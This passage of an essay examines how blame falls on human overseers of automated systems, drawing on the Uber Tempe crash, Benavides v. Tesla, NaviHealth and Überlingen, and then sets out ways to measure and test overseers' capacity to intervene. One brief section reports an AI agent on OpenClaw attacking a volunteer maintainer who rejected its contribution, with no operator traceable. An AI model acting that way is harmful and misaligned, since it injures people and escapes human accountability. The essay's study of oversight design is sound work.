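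The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the operator failing to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails, and is closely related to automation bias.

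The NTSB doesn't assign fault or liability, so this ranking is not a verdict on guilt. The ranking is also open to question, because the NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the distraction was typical, the company that created the conditions for it could have expected it, which weakens the case for treating those conditions as secondary.

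The criminal process concentrated on the operator. Soon after the crash, before the NTSB had published its preliminary findings, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she had not ruled out charges against the backup driver. In 2019, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was later charged with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, as an undesignated felony, which a court can later reclassify. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) records supervised probation, which NHPR puts at three years.

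Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, but only the operator got a criminal record. Because of her plea, no jury compared her conduct with Uber's.

The changes Uber made after the crash show how much it could have done before. It put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. Most of these changes needed no new technology. Uber also simulated the crash with newer software, and the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and did not hit Herzberg, though Uber ran the simulation itself and knew exactly which accident the software had to avoid.

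### A jury that could divide the fault

A federal jury in Miami considered a similar lapse of attention in the civil case *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

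Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's cruise control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owed about $243 million, made up of its share of about $129 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026.

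The jury thus held the driver twice as much at fault as the manufacturer, but it still penalized the manufacturer heavily despite the driver's obvious carelessness. One verdict cannot settle whether Awad and colleagues are right to worry about lenient juries.

Whether blame stops at the overseer depends partly on the legal procedure. McGee and Vasquez both took their eyes off the road because of a phone. In Tempe, prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with one crime, and Uber's part in the crash could at most reduce her guilt or her sentence. The Miami jury had to assign each party a percentage of the fault, so it had to consider what Tesla had done.

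### Staff who answer for an algorithm's decisions

Overseers outside transport rarely have to act within seconds. They may have hours to review a decision but little freedom to change it, because their employer controls how often they can disagree.

The American insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a 2023 lawsuit in which families of deceased patients alleged that the algorithm denied care that physicians had approved. The families also allege that UnitedHealth knew of a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. The complaint bases the error rate on denials that were reversed on appeal, and patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the rate for all denials could be much lower.

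UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that nH Predict was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The reviewers' freedom to decide is therefore central. In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers at NaviHealth, the subsidiary that ran the tool, had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

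For a twenty-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average, a reviewer could give one patient extra days only by giving others fewer. On this account, which no court has yet tested at trial, the reviewers had time, training and formal authority, but they could lose their jobs for using that authority. If so, their power to disagree was little more than what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

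The families nevertheless sued the company, not its staff, and public anger fell largely on the insurer and its algorithm. Human reviewers matter to the company's defence because a person's decision is harder to attribute to a faulty tool. But this falls short of a full moral crumple zone, in which the reviewers themselves would take the blame.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), an interview study of 16 American workers, describes more ordinary versions of this position. Only the five who worked in finance had to explain decisions made by an AI system. Their banks used automated systems to approve or refuse loans, and the employees told customers the results. One employee said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

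Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". The finance workers often could not see why the system had refused somebody. One could only apologise when the system approved a loan for one of two friends in very similar situations and refused the other. Others knew that some bankruptcies had followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster, but the system gave them little opportunity to record this or change the outcome. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases like these, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes even though the authority to decide has moved to the AI system.

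Five other participants used AI systems that allocated work or made recommendations their organisations expected them to follow. A recruiting director could reject the system's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." This pressure arose without a numerical target. An overseer who has to explain only her rejections has a reason to accept an output even when she doubts it.

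The study is small, and the workers described awkward conversations and frustration, not lawsuits or dismissals. It shows how people can be held responsible for decisions they did not make, but not how often this harms them.

The six healthcare workers in the study were in a different position because they kept the final decision. Tom Lawton and colleagues argued in the *Future Healthcare Journal* in 2024 that having the final decision protects clinicians less than it seems to. In their view, the usual arrangement, in which an AI system recommends and a clinician accepts or rejects, risks reducing the clinician's role to checking that the recommendation makes sense, while leaving them legally accountable for the result. Clinicians then become "liability sinks", held liable for recommendations they could neither fully understand nor control.

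A radiologist in the interview study wanted the software to warn him when its performance might be limited, for instance because a scan did not match its training data. Without that warning, he has the authority to overrule the software but knows less about when he should. Lawton and colleagues' argument, however, concerns where the law could place liability, and is not evidence that courts already hold many clinicians liable for AI errors.

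### Managers convicted for a staffing arrangement

Courts can also look beyond the operator when assigning blame. On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Skyguide, a Swiss air traffic control company, was responsible for that airspace. One controller was working two stations in Zurich while his colleague rested, a practice the company had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had degraded his radar system's collision warnings and disabled the main telephone line. A delayed flight at the second station also took up much of his attention.

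The Skyguide controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the passenger jet to descend. The jet's collision-avoidance system was instructing its crew to climb, while the cargo plane's was instructing its crew to descend. The passenger crew followed the controller. German investigators named his late response and the crew's decision to follow him as the immediate causes, but they also found that Skyguide's management had failed to ensure enough controllers were working during the night.

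In 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed the controller. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. It gave three of the managers suspended prison sentences and fined the fourth.

The managers had left one person to do the work of two, much as Uber later did, but no manager faced charges in Tempe. The comparison is limited because the controller was struggling with his duties, not ignoring them, so his conduct did not draw attention away from the managers. He had also died before the trial, so the court did not have to decide what punishment he deserved. The convictions still show that a criminal court can treat the conditions of an oversight role as someone's negligence, not merely as background to an overseer's mistake. They came too late to help the controller, whom a bereaved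 father had held personally to blame.

### How well the concept fits

Elish chose well-known accidents that illustrate her idea, and she says moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised event. Her cases can therefore show how moral crumple zones form, but not how often. To estimate their frequency, researchers would need a sample of failures chosen without regard to who took the blame, including those in which nobody blamed the operator.

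Elish herself describes one such case, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician quickly entered a certain incorrect series of commands, the software delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician repeated it. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Within days of the Tempe crash, television showed footage of the operator looking down. This suggests that early coverage affects who gets blamed, but the Therac-25 technician also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, which may explain the difference just as well.

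Elish defines the moral crumple zone as a misattribution of responsibility to somebody with limited control, but the degree of control varies widely, and some operators are partly at fault. The Therac-25 technician could do almost nothing, the Air France pilots had several minutes but poor training and confusing warnings, and Vasquez had a clear road ahead of her and a television show playing on her phone. Treating all of them as innocent victims of bad design would excuse real negligence. The better objection in Vasquez's case, which holds even if she was negligent, is that the criminal process made her the only person to answer for a failure that Uber's decisions had made more likely.

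People also sometimes blame the AI system itself. Killoran and Park think organisations should study this blame instead of dismissing it as irrational. They sort it into three kinds. "Ignorance" is blame from people who do not understand how the system works, and points to a lack of transparency. "Diminished control" is blame from people who say the system overruled them or left them unable to intervene, and points to too much authority having shifted away from humans. "Condemnation" is blame for crossing a moral line, and points to a failure in the norms governing the system's design or use. Killoran and Park have not tested whether sorting complaints this way leads investigators to the right cause.

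Sometimes nobody can identify an overseer to blame. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source AI system, attacked a volunteer who maintained a software project after he rejected its contribution. The agent had a constructed human identity and nobody could identify its operator, so the agent was the only identifiable actor. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone, in which blame settles on the nearest human, doesn't fit this case because no such human could be found. Nguyen and colleagues warn that blame can then fall on an AI system, which cannot bear consequences, while no person answers for the harm.

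For organisations with overseers, "diminished control" is the most useful of Killoran and Park's three kinds. An overseer who says "I couldn't change what it decided" may be describing a badly designed role or making an excuse. In Tempe, investigators could tell the difference because the car had recorded what the system detected, when it sounded an alert and where the operator was looking. A loan officer who says the system gave her no way to add a customer's medical history needs a similar record of what she could see and change at the time.

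## Measuring and recording what an overseer can do

The recordings in Tempe became useful only after a death. An organisation can also estimate in advance how likely an overseer is to prevent a particular kind of failure, and keep records that let others check the estimate later.

### Prevention as a chain

Each step of an intervention, from noticing the failure to stopping the harm, depends on the ones before it, so the chance of prevention is a product of conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

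P(prevent) = P(notice) × P(understand in time | notice) × P(authorised | notice, understand) × P(act effectively | notice, understand, authorised)

Suppose an overseer notices 60% of failures and understands half of those in time to act. She has permission to act in 90% of the cases she understands, and her action works in 90% of the cases where she has permission. Her chance of preventing a failure is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.24. About three in four failures would still happen, even though the rate at each step is at least 50%.

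The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so improving the weakest step usually helps most. Giving this overseer permission in every case would raise her chance only to 0.27, while a clearer display that let her understand 80% of the failures she notices would raise it to 0.39. If any factor is zero, so is the product. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. As the European Data Protection Supervisor notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

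The multiplication is exact only if testers measure each step under the conditions that the earlier steps create. A company might test diagnosis in a classroom, where an instructor points out the failure and nobody is in a hurry. The result is weak evidence of how often an overseer understands a failure she has just spotted herself while monitoring eleven other drones.

Each kind of failure also needs its own prevention rate. Suppose 90% of drone failures are dying batteries, which the supervisor prevents 80% of the time, and the other 10% are bad descents, which she never prevents. Her overall rate is 72%, which looks respectable even though nobody is guarding against bad descents.

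An overseer can respond in time only if the time available is at least as long as the time she needs. The time available runs from the first sign she could see to the last moment when an intervention would still work. The time needed is how long she takes to find the problem, understand it and respond. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) cites research on drivers who had to take over from automated cars. They typically needed around 10 seconds for basic control and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control. Drivers already watching the road can brake much sooner, so these figures apply best to overseers whose attention is elsewhere when the alert comes.

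Slower work can also leave an overseer too little time to judge. Wagner cites an estimate by Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He thinks guards would be unlikely to get much longer to assess an automated tip about a passenger. He uses the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person merely rubber-stamps an otherwise fully automated decision.

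How effectively an overseer can act depends on the controls. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that an interface should show the relevant part of the automated process, present the possible interventions, and let the user quickly start, finish and sometimes undo an intervention. In his example, a driver who sees small children approaching while her car is parking itself can pause the car until they have passed, or take over the manoeuvre.

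Many overseers can only let a system continue or halt it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) calls this "trivial monitoring" and argues that it leaves people particularly prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to stop the process. A pause button would help overseers who hesitate to intervene, because an unnecessary pause is much less disruptive than an unnecessary shutdown.

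The chain gives the chance that an overseer will prevent a failure, but not the reason when she doesn't. She may miss an alert because it came too late or because she was watching television. To measure capacity to intervene, testers therefore need people who are trying to do the job properly under realistic conditions, including the third hour of a dull shift. If most of them catch a failure and one overseer doesn't, she may be accountable for missing it. The NTSB made a similar comparison when it estimated what an attentive operator could have done in Tempe.

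### Hits and false alarms

Testers need two numbers to describe how well an overseer notices errors. The hit rate is the proportion of faulty outputs she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of correct outputs she flags. The hit rate alone is not enough, because an overseer who flags everything scores 100% without distinguishing faulty outputs from correct ones.

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why these rates vary. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell faulty outputs from correct ones. The response criterion is how much evidence she wants before she calls something faulty. Sensitivity comes from both rates:

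d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 people to act as factory inspectors and judge from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with advice from a classification system. The better of the two systems tested had a sensitivity (d′) of 2.3. It flagged 87% of the defective items and 13% of the intact ones. With 40% of the items defective, 82% of its alarms were correct.

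In a factory where only 1% of items were defective, the same system would produce about fifteen false alarms for every correct one. An inspector who began to ignore it would be responding to her experience that most of its alarms were false, even though the system detected defects as well as before.

The best criterion depends on how common faults are and on what each kind of mistake costs:

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)]

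Here p is the probability of a fault, and the four values are the payoffs for accepting a good item (V_TN), rejecting a good item (V_FP), rejecting a faulty item (V_TP) and accepting a faulty item (V_FN). A higher β* means the overseer should demand stronger evidence before rejecting an item. In the experiment, participants gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a faulty one, which makes β* equal to 1.

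The employer sets some of these payoffs, so a low hit rate can result from a disciplinary policy. If inspectors had lost five points for wrongly rejecting a good item, β* would have been 3. An inspector with a d′ of 2.3 would then do best to catch only 75% of defects, down from 87%, although she could see them just as well. The NaviHealth reviewers who reportedly risked dismissal for departing from the algorithm's predictions likewise had a strong incentive to accept them.

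### Rare failures and automation bias

Rarer faults also raise the criterion. With the experiment's original payoffs and a fault rate of 1%, β* would be 66. People do miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for targets in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

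In follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that the volunteers' criterion had shifted but their sensitivity had not fallen. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped them keep a better criterion afterwards. The volunteers were not professional overseers, and a screener who knows that a miss could bring down an aircraft may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that overseers who do well in tests with many faults may do worse when faults are rare.

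Automation bias makes the problem worse, because an overseer usually sees the system's answer before forming her own. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell at every level of experience. In the study itself (Dratsch et al., *Radiology*), the least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

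Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected similar findings from government. For example, police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Green also cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Completing a course on automation bias is therefore weak evidence that an overseer will resist it.

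Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest that experience may not reduce overreliance on an AI system, because each satisfactory answer encourages people to rely on it more, while severe errors may be too rare to correct them. The gap between how much people rely on the system and how much they should, which Kasneci and Kasneci call "calibration debt", may become visible only in a serious case. They offer this as a framework and present no new data on how common the risk is.

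People also err by overriding algorithms when they shouldn't. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. But staff who used a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Green thinks the evidence as a whole is against relying on human oversight. Exceptions like Allegheny County are a reason to test each role separately, since a general finding can't show whether oversight works in a particular workplace.

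### The overseer's share in the outcome

The prevention chain deals with one kind of failure at a time. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask instead how much of the variation in outcomes, over many decisions, comes from the human. They measure variation by entropy, which is information theory's measure of uncertainty. An event with only one possible result has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The human's share is:

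Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, and Y is everything the system contributed, such as its measurements and recommendation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who knows Y. The human's share is 0 if the system's output completely determines the action, and 1 if knowing the output does not help to predict the action at all.

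Suppose a bank's system recommends approving half of all loans and refusing the other half, and a loan officer reverses 5% of each kind. The uncertainty about the final decision is one bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces it to −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits, so the officer's share is 29%. If she reversed only 1% of recommendations, her share would be 8%.

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a model of a weapon system that classifies targets for a human operator. When the system was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share fell below 20%, and at more than three times it was close to zero, even though the operator always had the final word. The share was the same whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only abort it, but the model ignores the time either would take.

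In the inspection experiment, Douer and Meyer compared the share that people actually took with the share that would have been optimal.

| Participants' sensitivity (d′) | System's sensitivity (d′) | Optimal human share | Actual human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap arose when people who were bad at spotting defects worked with the accurate system. Together they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so these participants would have done better by always following its advice. Douer and Meyer attribute this mainly to participants overestimating their own ability. Participants still judged their own contribution fairly accurately when asked afterwards. That is some reason to ask overseers how much influence they have, which takes very little effort.

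A larger share is not always better, as the second row of the table shows. The formula measures influence, whether or not it does any good. A loan officer who ignored the system and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. The formula also doesn't account for the stakes. An officer who reversed one recommendation in a thousand would have a share of about 1%, even if those were the only cases that would have ruined somebody.

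The calculation also assumes stable conditions, but fatigue and learning change them. The 2018 model leaves out time pressure, which is the drone supervisor's main difficulty, and its optimal values assume a rational person who knows how accurate the system is. A very low share is still a useful warning that someone may be an overseer in name only, but a high share is not evidence that she can prevent harm.

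The formula cannot be applied to a single accident, because one event doesn't show the range of things that might have happened. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for single accidents. One compares the assessment a rational person would reach from all the available information with the one she would reach from only the system's information or only her own. The closer the assessment from all the information is to the one from the system's information, the smaller the human's contribution.

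The other measures how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew at the time:

Reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action)

U is the expected benefit of an action minus its expected cost. The score is 1 if the person chose the best available action and falls towards zero as the choice gets worse. Using expected values guards against hindsight, because an overseer who dismisses an alarm after hundreds of false ones may have acted reasonably even if this alarm was real. But the score depends on the scale the analyst chooses. An action whose U is one unit below the best scores 0.37, but if the analyst counts the same difference as two units, it scores 0.14. To use the measure fairly, an organisation should fix the scale before anything goes wrong.

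### Testing the role before deployment

Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found that none required agencies to test beforehand how well people and the algorithm work together. He wants agencies to have to publish a report before adopting an algorithm, justifying its use at all and supporting any proposed human oversight with evidence. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve it.

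Green suggests collecting the evidence in stages. Quick, cheap experiments with laypeople can show where the collaboration fails. Developers and agencies would then run experiments with the professionals who will do the work. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

For the drone company, the second stage could take place in a simulator. Trained supervisors would work full shifts with twelve simulated drones, failures would occur without warning, and testers would record the step in the chain at which each intervention failed. This test would quickly show that four seconds is too short. Testing can also help set a supervisor's workload. The nuclear industry, for example, tests whether a planned control-room crew is large enough.

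Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare this kind of testing with checklists. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been trained, has been told about automation bias, and has a stop button. It is cheap, but the drone company could tick every box. An empirical test would count how many errors overseers detect and correctly override while monitoring a system for a set time. This requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not carry over to another setting. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test when the software or the staff change.

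Langer and colleagues suggest using a test where a checklist leaves doubt, and the prevention chain helps identify those places. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether the landing command works and whether the supervisor has formal permission to use it. Finding out whether she notices a bad descent and understands it in time requires a test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 catalogue of checks, contains a similar distinction. One check is to confirm that an operator can take control at any time, and a vehicle with a steering wheel would pass it. Another is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which an inspector can't determine by looking at the controls.

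Real permission is harder to check than formal permission. Wagner proposes criteria for meaningful human agency because a person's presence shows so little about it. Wagner et al. (2025) ask what options the human has, what data she gets, whether she has enough time, and what oversight, accountability and liability come with her decisions. The NaviHealth reviewers' options, data and time might have looked satisfactory, but the last question would have revealed the threat of dismissal.

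### Seeded errors

A test before deployment measures how people perform when the job is new. Seeded errors, which are deliberately planted in the work, show whether they still catch faults months later. Airports use a version called threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software records a hit if the screener flags the image or a miss if she lets the bag through, then notifies her that it was a test.

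A bank can test its overseers with fictitious loan applications. A drone company can test a supervisor without crashing a real drone by replaying a recorded failure on her screen while a colleague watches the live aircraft. If the software announces the test as soon as the overseer raises the alarm, the test shows only whether she noticed and understood the problem. A separate drill is needed to check whether her command would have worked.

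How many seeded errors are enough depends on the claim the organisation wants to make. If an overseer's true catch rate were 90%, the chance that she would catch 29 errors in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. Catching all 29 therefore supports a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Twenty-eight would fall just short. The general rule for a perfect score is:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(target catch rate)

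To show with 95% confidence that she catches at least 90% of errors, an overseer has to catch 29 planted errors in a row, or 45 out of 46 if she is allowed one miss. Showing a 95% catch rate takes 59 in a row, and 99% takes 299. If a bank plants an error in one of every 200 applications and an officer decides 300 applications a day, she would need about four weeks to see 29 planted errors.

The calculation is valid only if the seeded errors resemble real ones and catching one doesn't affect the next. It applies only to known kinds of error, because people can't seed a failure they haven't imagined. An overseer with a true catch rate of 97% would miss at least one of the 29 errors about 59% of the time, so a miss is poor evidence that an individual overseer is bad at her job. Pooling the results of everyone in the same role gives an answer sooner, and the organisation is trying to assess the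 role.

Seeding also makes errors more common, which may make overseers more alert, as Wolfe and colleagues' experiments suggest. That would improve safety, but the catch rate is measured on a workload that contains seeded errors, so a company that stops seeding after a good result can no longer rely on it.

### Logs, overrides and a statement of limits

After a failure, investigators need to know how much time the overseer had. The log should therefore record when the system's data first indicated a problem, when the overseer got an alert, what was on her screen, what else needed her attention, when she responded, and when it became too late to act. Most systems could record the first two automatically. The last usually has to be calculated, which engineers can do in advance for common failures.

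Near misses deserve the same treatment, because they are more frequent than accidents and nobody yet has a reason to defend themselves. Investigators could code each incident using Chiodo and colleagues' classification, which distinguishes failures of the machine, the workflow, the interface and the human, as well as outside pressures. Late notification, too little reaction time and too little power count as workflow failures, so an investigator would not record them as human error. Fatigue counts as a human failure, though, so an investigator should still check whether the roster caused it.

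Override rates are easy to collect but can mislead. If a loan officer never overrides the system, the system may be excellent, or she may have stopped checking its recommendations. In Durham, in northern England, police officers had the final say on whether suspects went to court or to a rehabilitation programme, but EDPS reports that they frequently followed an algorithm's risk scores. European and British data protection guidance has treated too much agreement with a system as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green objects that this rewards overrides whether or not they are right, even though people often override correct recommendations. The organisation should therefore record whether each override turned out to be right, where it can find out, and use seeded cases to estimate how many wrong recommendations the overseer accepted.

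Records should also show what happened to the person who disagreed. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This requirement may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the easier choice, as the recruiting director in Lee and colleagues' study found. Asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements would make the burden more equal. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that operators write their justifications for high-stakes decisions in their own words.

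The results belong in a short statement of what the overseer can and cannot do, signed by the role designer. For the drone supervisor, the statement might contain the following invented figures.

| Failure | Warning time | Test result | Safeguard the company relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing battery | 2 minutes | Prevented in 29 of 29 trials | Supervisor's landing command |
| Bad descent | 4 seconds | Prevented in 0 of 40 trials | Drone stops and hovers by itself |
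| Two failures at once | Varies | Not tested | None; fleet stays grounded in high winds |

A result of 0 out of 40 supports a prevention rate below about 7% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't prove that prevention is impossible. The third row may be the most useful, because to fill it in, somebody has to admit that a safeguard is missing. The statement should lapse when the software, the number of drones or the alert times change.

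The role designer should sign the document because she controls these conditions. The supervisor should be able to add objections, but her signature must not count as a promise that she can cope with the conditions.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act cover parts of this for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate, understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. These abilities correspond roughly to the four steps of the prevention chain. But the article sets no minimum time for any of them and does not explicitly require testing whether overseers catch errors. For remote biometric identification, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a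 match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. Article 12 requires developers to make this logging possible so that deployers can monitor the system and identify risks.

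Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The list includes the identity of the people who verified a match, but not what they saw or how long they had. Investigators with only this information would know whom to question, but not what those people could have done. Deployers who want to know that will have to record more.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

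### How tests and records can go wrong

Tests can become a formality when screeners learn to recognise the stock images, managers schedule the simulator for a quiet morning, and an auditor merely files the result. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. Unannounced tests on ordinary shifts, with fresh material and an outside examiner, make such a defence harder. It matters even more that the company decide beforehand how it will respond to a bad result, such as by reducing the number of drones or suspending the service, because a test is only for show if no result could change the role.

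Green's deeper worry is that effective oversight can make an unjust system look respectable, making it harder for critics to argue that an agency should not use it at all. Good tests do not remove this worry, because overseers could catch 95% of the errors they look for in a face-scanning system that the police should not be using. Green's proposed report therefore has to justify the algorithm before it discusses the people who oversee it.

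Employers can also use the records against the overseer. A log that shows she had four seconds of warning in one case will also show that she took nine seconds to answer an easy alert in another. Some of these uses are legitimate. The tablet data in Tempe contradicted the operator's account, and an overseer who ignores a clear warning with two minutes to spare should not escape responsibility because the data is missing. But an employer might also unfairly discipline her for missing one seed out of 29, hold her to a score that a rested colleague achieved in a simulator, or cite her response time without mentioning the six other alerts on her screen. The organisation can prevent much of this by judging the role on pooled results, giving overseers access to their own records, and requiring anyone who cites a response time as evidence to disclose the workload and the warning time.

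Even accurate records may not soften public blame, because observers may blame an overseer despite accepting that she was less able to act, as in Beckers and colleagues' driving study. But a signed statement of her limits, dated before the accident, would be available on the first day, when reporters are looking for a cause, and would be harder to dismiss as an excuse than anything she said afterwards.

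The records are more likely to influence people who must give reasons for their decisions, such as a disciplinary panel, a safety investigator or a court, which might base legal presumptions on them. They are also useful when no accident has happened. A company that has seen its supervisors fail to stop a bad descent in all 40 trials can make its drones hover without waiting for one to hit a pedestrian.

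## Limiting how much one person oversees

A supervisor who prevents all 29 battery failures while watching twelve drones may prevent far fewer while watching twenty. Each extra drone takes some of her attention and makes it more likely that two will need her at once. Companies still have a strong reason to enlarge the span of control, because doing so spreads one person's wages over more machines.

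### From fan-out to waiting time

Robotics researchers estimate capacity with fan-out, the number of similar robots that one person can run effectively at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) traces the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. Fan-out depends on neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). NT is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and IT is how long the person needs to restore that performance.

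Each robot goes through a cycle of NT + IT minutes and occupies the person for IT of them. The number of robots she can fit into one cycle is therefore:

N = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. One supervisor can handle 9/1 + 1 = 10 such drones, because she can help each one for a minute and return to the first just as its nine minutes run out.

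This works only if the drones take turns and she notices each one immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT) to the formula. A drone may wait because the supervisor is helping another one, or because she hasn't realised that it needs her:

N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits two minutes, her capacity falls from ten drones to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone can actually control.

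The correction treats waiting time as known, but waiting itself grows with the number of drones. A simple queueing model shows how quickly. Suppose each system asks for help at random, every ten minutes on average, and each request takes one minute on average. With n systems, the overseer is busy for a fraction ρ = n/10 of the time. The chance that a request waits longer than t minutes is:

P(wait > t) = ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ)t)

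| Systems | Time the overseer is busy | Average wait | Chance of waiting over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 26 seconds | 7% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 minute | 18% |
| 7 | 70% | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 38% |
| 9 | 90% | 9 minutes | 74% |

If she oversees nine systems instead of five, her work less than doubles, but the average wait becomes nine times as long. With ten, the number the original formula allows, requests arrive as fast as she can handle them, and the queue grows without limit.

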